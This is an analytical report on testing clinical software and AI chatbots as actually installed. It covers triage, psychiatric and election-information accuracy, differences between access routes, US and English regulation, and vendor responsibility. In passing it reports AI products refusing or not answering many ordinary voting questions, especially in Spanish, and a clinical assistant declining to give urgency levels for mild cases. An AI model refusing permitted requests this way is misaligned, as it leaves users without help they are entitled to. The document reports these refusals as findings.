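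These percentages don't measure how many patients would be harmed. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, and a reply that recommended nothing would have failed 37% of the cases. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their automatic grader was strict and often counted a step as missing if the answer only implied it.

The researchers first typed the 100 original cases into clinical products by hand, in April and May 2026. Some of the companies later gave them API access, and they ran the automated tests in May and June. For every product with both results, the hand-typed result was worse.

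Several explanations are possible. The products may have improved since the earlier test, especially since the researchers had shown each company its own results. A company may also instruct its model to give short answers on the website, which would lower its score on a test where most errors are omissions. Or the API that a company opens to researchers may be configured differently from the website. If so, the published 2.9% to 5.4% describes a version that doctors don't use, much like the English hospital's test copy, which had alerts that were missing from its live system.

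This also casts some doubt on the NYU result. The NYU team typed questions into the clinical products, but probably reached the general models through their APIs. If typing by hand lowers scores, the comparison was unfair to the clinical products. Someone would have to test both routes on the same day to find out by how much.

Wu and colleagues also tried adding an instruction to give complete recommendations. This improved the general models but made the clinical products worse, probably because those products already had carefully written instructions. A hospital could therefore make a product less safe by adding a sensible-looking instruction, and would need to test the product to find out.

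### Medical emergencies

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a health assistant for the public, in January 2026. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes the product's first independent safety test, published on 23 February. The researchers wrote 60 patient scenarios and presented each under 16 conditions, such as the patient having no insurance or somebody playing down the symptoms. They ran each of the 960 combinations once, so the test could not measure how much the answers varied between runs.

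ChatGPT Health advised care that was too slow in 51.6% of the emergencies. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) found from the released data that this figure covers only four scenarios, two about asthma and two about diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes. Each scenario came in 16 versions, and ChatGPT Health underrated the urgency of 33 of the 64. The figure apparently excludes the strokes and severe allergic reactions that ChatGPT Health handled well, because the scoring accepted more than one level of urgency for them.

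If the 64 answers were independent, the margin of error would be about 12 percentage points. But four scenarios about two illnesses are too few to estimate how often the product misses emergencies in general.

Other researchers have since given the same scenarios to other systems. Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test*, ran all 960 prompts on OpenEvidence. Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not test ChatGPT Health, which was unavailable in Australia, so they gave the basic version of each scenario to six general models through APIs. They also rewrote the scenarios in a patient's words and tried different answer formats. These are the results for the four emergencies:

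| System | Version of the scenarios | Form of answer | Emergencies underrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Health | All 16 conditions | Letter from A to D | 51.6% |
| ChatGPT Health | Basic version only | Letter from A to D | 25% (1 of 4) |
| OpenEvidence | All 16 conditions | Letter from A to D | 12.5% |
| Six general models | Basic version only | Letter from A to D | 16.7% |
| Six general models | In a patient's words | Letter from A to D | 21% |
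| Six general models | In a patient's words | Free text | 50% |

The last two rows come from the same models and messages, but the failure rate more than doubles when the models answer freely. In every free-text failure, the model told the patient to get care the same day. The graders scored this as the level below an emergency, which means care within 24 to 48 hours. Many answers also told the patient to check for a symptom and go to hospital if it was present. A patient could have replied, but the test ended after one message.

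Free-text answers can also score better than multiple-choice ones. In a separate experiment on one asthma case, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in all 25 of its free-text answers, but in none of the 25 where it had to choose a letter. A sentinel test should therefore use the answer format that the product's users see, and testers should keep the full replies so others can check the grading.

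The comparison between ChatGPT Health and OpenEvidence is more informative, because both products got the same 960 prompts. OpenEvidence missed fewer emergencies, and none when the prompt included measurements such as blood results. Remarks from people who played down the symptoms also affected its advice less. epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026) gives an odds ratio of 11.7 for the effect of such remarks on ChatGPT Health. At that ratio, a remark would raise a 10% chance of less urgent advice to about 57%. For OpenEvidence the odds ratio was 1.08, so the remarks had no detectable effect.

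Both products over-alerted on the harmless cases. OpenEvidence recommended unnecessarily urgent care in 68.0% of the cases that patients could have managed at home, and ChatGPT Health did so in 64.8%. OpenEvidence also declined to give an urgency level for 65 of the 960 prompts, all of them mild cases without measurements. Jia and colleagues counted these refusals separately, which seems right, since a refusal is neither a false alarm nor a correct answer.

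### Messages about self-harm

The Mount Sinai team also tested an alert that should direct people at high risk of suicide to a crisis line. It appeared in some lower-risk scenarios but not when users described specific plans to harm themselves.

If the alert is a separate part of the product rather than something the model writes, researchers who use only an API would not see this failure. Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) used an API in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*. In March 2026 they gave 112 psychiatric cases once to each of 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with instructions that defined four levels of urgency. They did not test the apps through which the public uses these models.

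The models underrated the urgency of 23 of 415 emergencies, or 5.5%. The 95% interval is wide, from 1.8% to 15.9%, because the trials share the same few cases and models. In all 23, the models advised care within 24 to 48 hours, often after recognising that the person was deteriorating badly but noting no active suicidal intent. They reported high confidence in all 23, so a filter that passed only uncertain answers to a human would have caught none of these errors. In the other 763 of their 786 errors, the models advised care that was too urgent.

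This failure rate is much lower than ChatGPT Health's, but the two tests used different cases, and the models in this one were told that their task was psychiatric triage, which a distressed person using an app wouldn't tell them. The lower rate therefore doesn't show that chatbots are safer with psychiatric emergencies than with physical ones.

### Which company ran the model?

Weilnhammer and colleagues reached the models through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to the companies running them. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so several companies may offer the same one, such as Llama 4 Maverick. One company might compress the model to save money or use different software, so its answers could differ from another company's.

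The researchers left the choice of company to OpenRouter's default routing. Their results therefore can't show whether an error came from the model or from the way one company ran it. Comparing these hosting companies would be the closest match to comparing hospitals that use one product, and it would be much cheaper. Suppose that one company's version misses 5.5% of emergencies and another's misses 10%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, a tester would need roughly

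$$\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2 \times (0.055 \times 0.945 + 0.10 \times 0.90)}{(0.10-0.055)^2} \approx 550$$

trials per company. That is 20 runs of each of the study's 28 emergencies, which a program could finish in hours. The tester would have to fix the hosting company for every request and use the same instructions and settings throughout.

Models are also best tested soon after release. When Weilnhammer and colleagues tried to repeat some failed requests in August, Grok-3 and Grok-4 were no longer available through OpenRouter.

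### Wrong answers for voters

The 2026 US midterm elections prompted some very large tests of chatbots. These tests concern missed votes rather than missed diagnoses, but they raise the same question about access routes. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports on 151,872 answers from seven products, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Gemini. The questions covered 63 close races and used the exact wording of common Google searches. Gardner's nonprofit, Innovating for the Public Good, commissioned the test.

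In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% could have led someone to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. One in three of Claude's voting answers was wrong or outdated, compared with one in four of Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's.

Gardner does not describe how the questions were submitted and leaves the full methodology to a later report. If some of the questions went through a developer interface, safeguards that voters would have encountered on the website may have been inactive.

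Some election safeguards are part of the consumer product. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* describes a pop-up that Anthropic announced in 2024, which would send Claude users with election questions to a voting information site. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) announces that ChatGPT would display voting information from a partner organisation. Someone querying the models through an API would normally see neither.

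A pop-up doesn't correct the text underneath it, so testers who grade only the text would find about the same error rate on both routes. Voters who read the website's pop-up would still be somewhat better protected. Testers should therefore record everything the system displays, as in Leapfrog's hospital test, preferably with screenshots.

A direct comparison of the two routes would need far fewer than 150,000 answers. If Claude gave a wrong answer one time in three through the API, and the safeguards reduced this to one in five on the website, about 170 questions by each route would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Two people could type those into the website in a day while a program sent the same questions through the API.

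Partnerships with election organisations do not guarantee correct answers. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) describes a *Washington Post* test in which six chatbots produced more than 3,000 voter guides for addresses in every US county. ChatGPT included a Senate race in Missouri that was not taking place, and Claude listed local politicians in Wyoming as candidates for federal office. The companies behind both chatbots had advertised such partnerships.

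Error rates from such tests are hard to compare. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that the company Forum AI found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections. Gardner's figure for clear factual errors across all questions is 5.1%. The two tests used different questions, partly different products and probably different standards for what counts as an error, so the gap doesn't show that chatbots became more accurate between May and October.

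Safeguards can also be missing from one route to a model by accident. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes a gap that affected contractors' conversations for 11 months. Tests of the public website would not have revealed it.

### When the source is false

Some failures come from the documents a product retrieves. On 20 October 2026, the firm Wedgewood Polls admitted inventing its survey results. Innovating for the Public Good's *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (2026) reports that the firm had appeared in chatbots' answers about 15 races. Major poll aggregators had also used its numbers, so a chatbot that preferred well-known sources could easily have repeated them.

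A test of the model alone could not have found this, because the false polls were on the web, not in the model. A hospital can check for the same weakness by putting an outdated methotrexate guideline into the document collection of a disconnected test copy of its assistant. The assistant should then notice the date or the conflict with other sources. Using the live collection would be too risky because a doctor might get the outdated advice.

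Waiting for election questions to turn up in real use would be slow because they are rare. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports an analysis of 250,000 conversations, which found that about 0.51% of US conversations on Claude's consumer app concerned elections or voting, or about five in every 1,000.

Language is also worth varying. Gardner reports that the products refused to answer, returned an error or gave no answer for 32% of voting questions in Spanish and 14% of the same questions in English. A hospital with many Spanish-speaking patients would miss such a difference if it tested its patient chatbot only in English.

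### An earlier test with local X-rays

Radiologists and computer scientists in Canada tried local testing before chatbots became popular. In *The Challenge Dataset*, Sanayei, Abdalla and colleagues (2022) collected 410 chest X-rays from one hospital organisation in Ontario, deliberately including rare, dangerous and difficult findings. They tested four image classifiers on the X-rays, one from an outside developer and three trained on openly available data.

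Sensitivity, the share of abnormal images a classifier flags, was 20.7% lower than the developers had reported (95% interval 13.5% to 29.1%). Specificity, the share of normal images it correctly passes, was 10.5% lower. The shortfall in sensitivity grew to 43.4% for critical findings. One missed finding was air trapped in the middle of the chest, which can be a sign of a torn airway or gullet.

The developers' figures would have led the hospital to overestimate the classifiers' performance on these cases. But the shortfall doesn't isolate the effect of the site, because the researchers chose difficult images and the classifiers might have done worse on them in any hospital. Separating the two effects would require testing the classifiers on equally difficult images from several hospitals.

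These X-rays were real and the test took place before deployment, so it was not a full sentinel test. It was still manageable, since Sanayei and colleagues estimated that a site needs about 400 images, or 1% of the 40,000 their own site produced each year. A hospital could keep such a set and reuse it after each update, as long as the developer never gets the images for training.

### One product at many sites

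The Canadian study tested several models at one site, and most of the chatbot studies tested several products through one account or API. The hospital ordering tests instead compared many installations of the same product and found gaps of more than 60 percentage points between hospitals. None of the AI studies above can show whether a language-model product varies as much between installations.

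The tests come closest to separating the effect of a product from that of its underlying model when they compare different products from one supplier. In the NYU test, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did better than OpenEvidence on the hospital's own questions, while Google's AI-generated search results only tied with OpenEvidence. This suggests that the product around a model matters, but Google may use a different model for search, which could also explain the difference.

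There are enough sites for a proper study. Doximity told Palmer that 150 health systems use its AI tools. Suppose that 20 hospitals with the same assistant each ran the same 46 sentinel cases ten times, and that the assistant caught 90% of the dangers on average. Variation between runs would give each hospital's score a standard error of at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{460}} \approx 0.014$$

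or 1.4 percentage points. If all 20 installations were identical, the best and worst scores would typically be about five points apart. A much wider range would have to come from differences between the sites, including any mistakes by their testers. Because every hospital would get the same cases, an easier set of cases could not explain it, as it sometimes can with Leapfrog scores.

Such a study would also help locate the fault. If all 20 assistants failed to warn about daily methotrexate, the cause would most likely be the model or the supplier's instructions. If only three failed, staff at those sites could look for the cause by comparing their document collections, data links and filters with those of the other 17, which a test at a single site would not allow.

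## Who should run the tests, and what should follow from a failure?

Staff at each hospital have to run most of the tests because the system as installed exists only there. Outsiders should watch a sample of the tests. Neither the United States nor England has a national rule that requires hospitals to take a sentinel test or fix the problems it reveals. Both countries rely mainly on hospitals and vendors to vouch for themselves.

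### Who pays, and who sees the results?

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who sees the results | What it encourages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leapfrog | Leapfrog runs the test, and hospitals supply the staff time | The public, by hospital name | Raising the score, by repairs or by gaming |
| ePRaSE | An NHS-endorsed programme runs it, and hospitals supply the staff time | The hospital; everyone else sees results without names | Honest answers, though a hospital can ignore a bad result |
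| Vendor's own test | The vendor | The vendor and whoever it chooses to tell | Picking cases that the product passes |
| Outside audit | A regulator, insurer or hospital | Whoever ordered the audit | Finding faults, if the audited party can't dismiss the auditor |

Vendors are best placed to repair a product for all their customers at once. The Medi-Span bench test led the product's maker to start adding the missing route checks. Some vendors also give hospitals tools for local testing. Epic, the largest US record vendor, released free software in 2024 for checking predictive models on a hospital's own patients. The software measures performance on real cases, so, like a silent trial, it will seldom test how a model handles a rare danger.

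England's NHS purchasing list shows the risk of taking the vendor's word. HSSIB counted 21 manufacturers of prescribing software on the list, and the body that runs it doesn't check their self-assessments. Buyers tended to assume that a listed product was safe, although none of the requirements for listing is specific to prescribing.

Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older people, offers a recent example of an outside check. Its WISeR pilot uses AI in six states to help decide whether to approve treatments in advance. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) describes records that a campaign group obtained through a lawsuit. In the first three months, Medicare officials sent compliance demands to four of the six AI vendors over problems such as late decisions and apparently wrong denials. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the approval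 rate rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. If the clinicians let all the AI's approvals stand, they approved 22 of every 38 requests that the AI had not, or 58%.

The vendors earn part of the savings from denials, so they had little financial reason to look for wrong ones. The officials did look, but the public learned the results only because somebody sued.

### Should the results be public?

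The Leapfrog Group publishes results to help employers and patients choose safer hospitals and to give hospitals a reason to improve. The evidence that publication leads to improvement is fairly good, since hospitals that narrowly missed the top label improved more over the following year. Co and colleagues want to go further and require every hospital to take the test at least once a year and report its results. NHS England's digital staff similarly told HSSIB that they wanted assurance to rest on "demonstrated safety performance rather than supplier self-declaration", which is possible only if somebody outside the hospital sees the results.

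The case for anonymity is that these tests depend on what staff choose to write down. HSSIB cites research showing that health workers often keep quiet about safety incidents because they fear blame or expect nothing to change. A tester whose hospital will appear in a league table has a similar reason to score a doubtful response generously. Hospitals may also improve without public pressure. The ePRaSE team told Health Tech Digital that evidence was emerging of improvement among trusts that had taken consecutive rounds. But those trusts chose to come back, so they were probably keener than the rest.

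When results are published, hospitals also suffer for bad luck. A hospital whose system would catch 65% of all possible orders has about a 23% chance of scoring below 60%, and so failing publicly, on a test with 46 usable orders drawn at random.

A reasonable compromise would be to publish whether a hospital took the test and whether it fixed any potentially fatal failures, and to give the full score only to the hospital and a regulator. Results for each product could also be public, since buyers need them. England would have to publish these carefully, because several systems in the 45-hospital roll-out were each used by only one hospital, so naming the product would identify the hospital.

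### What US hospitals must do now

The nearest thing to a federal testing rule comes from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS). Since 2022, it has required hospitals to declare each year whether they have assessed themselves against the SAFER Guides, eight checklists for the safe use of electronic records. Co and colleagues note that the guides include the Leapfrog test. The answer hardly mattered at first, since in 2023 CMS accepted either "yes" or "no" and hospitals lost points only for leaving it blank.

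The rule is now stricter. CMS's *Calendar Year 2026 Medicare Promoting Interoperability Program Guide* (2026) tells hospitals to answer "yes" for all eight of the 2025 guides. A hospital that misses this or any other requirement of the programme loses three quarters of its annual increase in Medicare inpatient rates. If the increase is 3% and the hospital receives $100 million a year in these payments, they rise by $750,000 instead of $3 million. Critical access hospitals, which are mostly small and rural, are paid 100% of their reasonable costs instead of 101% if they miss a requirement.

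That penalty is serious, but it is tied to the wrong requirement. The hospital has to declare only that it completed a self-assessment, not that its system caught any dangerous orders. It could truthfully answer "yes" after discovering that half its alerts were off. The parallel scheme for individual clinicians also requires little proof. According to Ontada's *2025 MIPS Promoting Interoperability High Priority Practices SAFER Guide Fact Sheet*, they needn't submit any documents, though they should keep their assessment in case of an audit.

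The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies, issued voluntary guidance in September 2025. It advises hospitals to validate AI tools locally, monitor them after launch and report safety events confidentially, but accreditation does not require them to do so.

### The disclosures that end in December 2026

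The federal government is also about to require less of vendors. Since January 2025, certified health record software that offers a predictive tool, such as an alert for sepsis, has had to give users 31 facts about it, including who paid for the tool, what data it was trained on, and how the developer validated it and will monitor it. Vendors have also had to manage the tool's risks. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification programme, removed both requirements in a rule known as HTI-5, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026). The change takes effect on 28 December.

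According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC's reasons were that clinicians rarely opened these "model cards", that compliance discouraged investment, and that algorithm safety was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration and anti-discrimination rules. The government expects HTI-5 as a whole, which also drops 14 of 60 certification criteria, to save $1.55 billion. The EHR Association (2026), which represents record vendors, welcomed many of the changes but didn't mention the model cards in its statement.

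A large majority of the public comments opposed removing them. Some commenters pointed out that the real readers were hospital purchasing and safety teams, not doctors on shift, which answers the first of ONC's reasons well. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) warned before the rule was final that it would weaken oversight.

Model cards describe a product rather than a particular installation, so they cannot replace sentinel tests. A hospital cannot learn from a card whether its own sepsis alert is on. Staff can still use the card to write better test cases. For instance, if a vendor validated a tool only on adults, a hospital that treats children could start with pediatric cases.

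The loss of the risk-management duty may matter more. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports that vendors will no longer face certification audits of how they monitor *model drift*, the change in a tool's performance as patients and data change. Hospitals can still demand both the facts and the monitoring in their contracts, and Nonalgorithmic advises them to ask again with every model update. A large health system can probably insist on this, but a small hospital may have to accept the vendor's standard terms.

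### England has rules but no enforcement

English law already requires both the manufacturer and the hospital to produce safety documents. The manufacturer must write a hazard log and a *safety case*, a reasoned argument that the product is safe to release. The hospital then writes its own versions for the system as configured.

HSSIB found that nobody enforces these standards nationally. Some NHS England staff thought the job belonged to the Care Quality Commission, which inspects hospitals. The commission told HSSIB that it could ask whether a safety case existed but would be unlikely to assess one, because that takes technical skill. Its inspectors look mainly at outcomes, so they may not examine the software unless somebody has already linked it to an error.

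In 2019 HSSIB's predecessor recommended that the NHS consider making ePRaSE an annual requirement. Seven years later the test is still voluntary, and HSSIB's 2026 report only encourages hospitals and manufacturers to take part. The report does formally recommend a national set of minimum safety requirements for prescribing software. Some people HSSIB consulted objected that strict standards could constrain established products or drive manufacturers out of England, but on balance there was support.

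New legislation will allow penalties for hospitals and manufacturers that ignore information standards. But HSSIB could not establish how anyone would monitor compliance, and the penalties would change little without monitoring.

### Should hospitals test AI the same way?

Co and colleagues propose that hospitals test AI used in medication ordering with an approach like Leapfrog's, at least once a year and perhaps more often. They expect AI tools to vary even more between hospitals than rule-based software does, because hospitals' data differ and small changes in the data can shift performance. They mention recent tests that support this but give no figures.

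They also argue that AI systems will keep learning after installation. This is less true of today's language models, most of which don't change until the supplier releases a new version, but frequent new versions are an equally good reason to retest.

The proposal comes from people with a stake in the method, since Classen helped to develop the Leapfrog tool. The Institute of Medicine earlier supported testing installed systems in general, and the people who urged HSSIB to promote ePRaSE were talking about ordinary prescribing software. Nobody seems to have published a pilot of the AI version, or an objection to it. Stanford comes closest to a pilot, since it reruns clinician-approved cases after each model update, but these cover only its own tasks.

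Alternatively, a national network of AI assurance laboratories could test products before hospitals install them. The laboratories could pay for thousands of runs and expert graders. Like product certification, however, they would not test the system as installed in each hospital, so they could reduce the testing hospitals must do but not replace it.

The proposed testing method is easier to defend than the yearly interval. Testing once a year suits software whose rules change slowly, but even then it leaves long gaps between tests.

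### Who has to repair a failure?

Several manufacturers told HSSIB that their responsibility for safety ends once a hospital configures the product, even though they design it to be configured. HSSIB contrasts this with civil aviation, where the manufacturer must approve all changes to safety-critical software, including its configuration.

One English trust adapted its adult prescribing system for children without clearly understanding the hazards this introduced. A four-year-old girl then received about ten times the intended dose of a blood thinner, five times over one weekend, and a later scan showed a new bleed in her brain. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Electronic patient records pose risk to safety, watchdog warns* gives the doses as 15,000 units instead of 1,520. Entering a sentinel case with a tenfold overdose for a small child before the adapted system went live could have exposed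 the problem.

A practical way to find where a fault lies is to run the failed case on the vendor's standard version. If that version also fails, the vendor has something to fix. If it catches the danger, the cause is probably in the hospital's settings or connections. Both patterns appear in the Medi-Span study. Hospitals have most of the work to do on age-related orders, because the fully enabled product caught them. The vendor is responsible for fixing the product's own misses on route orders, even though most hospitals had covered that gap with restricted menus.

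A failure can involve more than one product. England's medicines regulator told HSSIB that many prescribing systems don't check allergies but query another record system and display the result. If no warning appears, either product or the link between them could be at fault, and each vendor can blame the other. The contracts should therefore make one party responsible for finding the cause, regardless of who pays for the repair.

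Hospitals need to settle who runs the tests and what follows from a failure before they sign a contract. Safety staff told HSSIB that they often have no leverage after the purchase, and some vendors demand a non-disclosure agreement before they will share safety documents. A useful contract would give the hospital the right to test the product and to share failures with other customers, and would set a deadline for fixing dangerous failures. Requiring the vendor's approval only for local changes that remove a protection against a potentially fatal error seems more workable than requiring it for every local change, as in aviation, which would probably slow hospitals down too much.

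The hospital has to protect patients while it waits for the vendor's repair. If its system accepts orders for daily methotrexate for arthritis, the hospital can remove the daily option from the menu or have a pharmacist check every methotrexate order. If it uses an AI assistant, it can stop the assistant from drafting methotrexate orders.

A vendor that learns of a failed sentinel case should also have to tell every customer with the same product. In England, some staff recorded penicillin allergies as allergies to penicillamine, a different drug that appears next to penicillin in alphabetical lists. Patients then received penicillin, and at least one died. A hospital pharmacist had reported the problem in 2019, but the national alert came only in 2025. HSSIB found that hospitals and manufacturers still share such problems mainly through informal networks.

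### When to test again

If a fault is equally likely to appear on any day of the year, it goes undetected for six months on average under annual testing. Testing after each known change shortens that to days for faults caused by the change. NHS England's staff would expect a new test after a workflow redesign, as well as after upgrades and configuration changes. The system should also be tested again when it is used for a new group of patients, such as children.

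Manufacturers and hospital staff told HSSIB that some prescribing software now changes continuously instead of quarterly, so a full test after every change would be impractical. A team that needed three hours per test would spend 156 hours a year testing weekly updates. It makes more sense to run a short set of the most dangerous cases after each update and the full test once a year or after a major change. The annual test is still necessary because suppliers sometimes change a model without telling anyone.

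Hospitals need a private set of cases for routine testing, because they have to wait 120 days between attempts at Leapfrog's scored test. They also need to know what each update contains, but several told HSSIB that manufacturers may send only a release note, without an updated safety case.

### Secret cases that hospitals can still challenge

The test cases have to stay secret to prevent gaming, but secrecy also makes flawed cases harder to find and correct. ePRaSE's typing errors were discovered partly because researchers watched people take the test. Leapfrog doesn't show hospitals most of the orders they missed, so they can't dispute the expected answers for those orders.

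Small collections of cases also become familiar. The second version of ePRaSE has 114 scenarios, five of which every hospital gets. If the software draws the other 40 evenly from the remaining 109, a hospital that takes the same version twice will meet about

$$5 + 40 \times \frac{40}{109} \approx 20$$

of its 45 tasks again.

An independent panel could handle hospitals' challenges to test cases. The hospital's clinicians would see the disputed case under a promise of confidentiality, and the panel would decide whether the expected answer was right. If it was wrong, the organisers would correct every score it had affected and publish the case with the reasons. They could also retire some sound cases each year and release them as practice material. Writing replacements would cost money, and the Leapfrog Group already finds new cases expensive.

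Every case that a tester types into an assistant built on a language model may end up in the supplier's logs, and from there in the training data for the next model. Older software mostly lacks this risk. Contracts can forbid training on test cases, but a hospital would have trouble proving a breach, so it should hold some cases back for testing major updates.

### Hospitals with few staff

In one round of ePRaSE, 16 of the 59 registrants went no further than the opening questions, although the test takes only a few hours. Their reasons are unknown, and they may not all have been small organisations. But HSSIB heard that job cuts had affected digital teams, and that the project team that chooses a prescribing system usually disbands once the system is running. The people who knew the configuration best may therefore have moved on by the time a test finds a fault.

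Testing language models takes more work and rarer skills, because someone has to automate the runs and check the grader. A small hospital probably employs no one who can do this. Twenty such hospitals could share one full-time tester, who would have about 11 working days a year for each. The tester would maintain the cases and the grading, while each hospital supplied a prescriber and access to its system. Vendors could pay for the post through a fee on each contract, as long as they had no say in hiring or the choice of cases.
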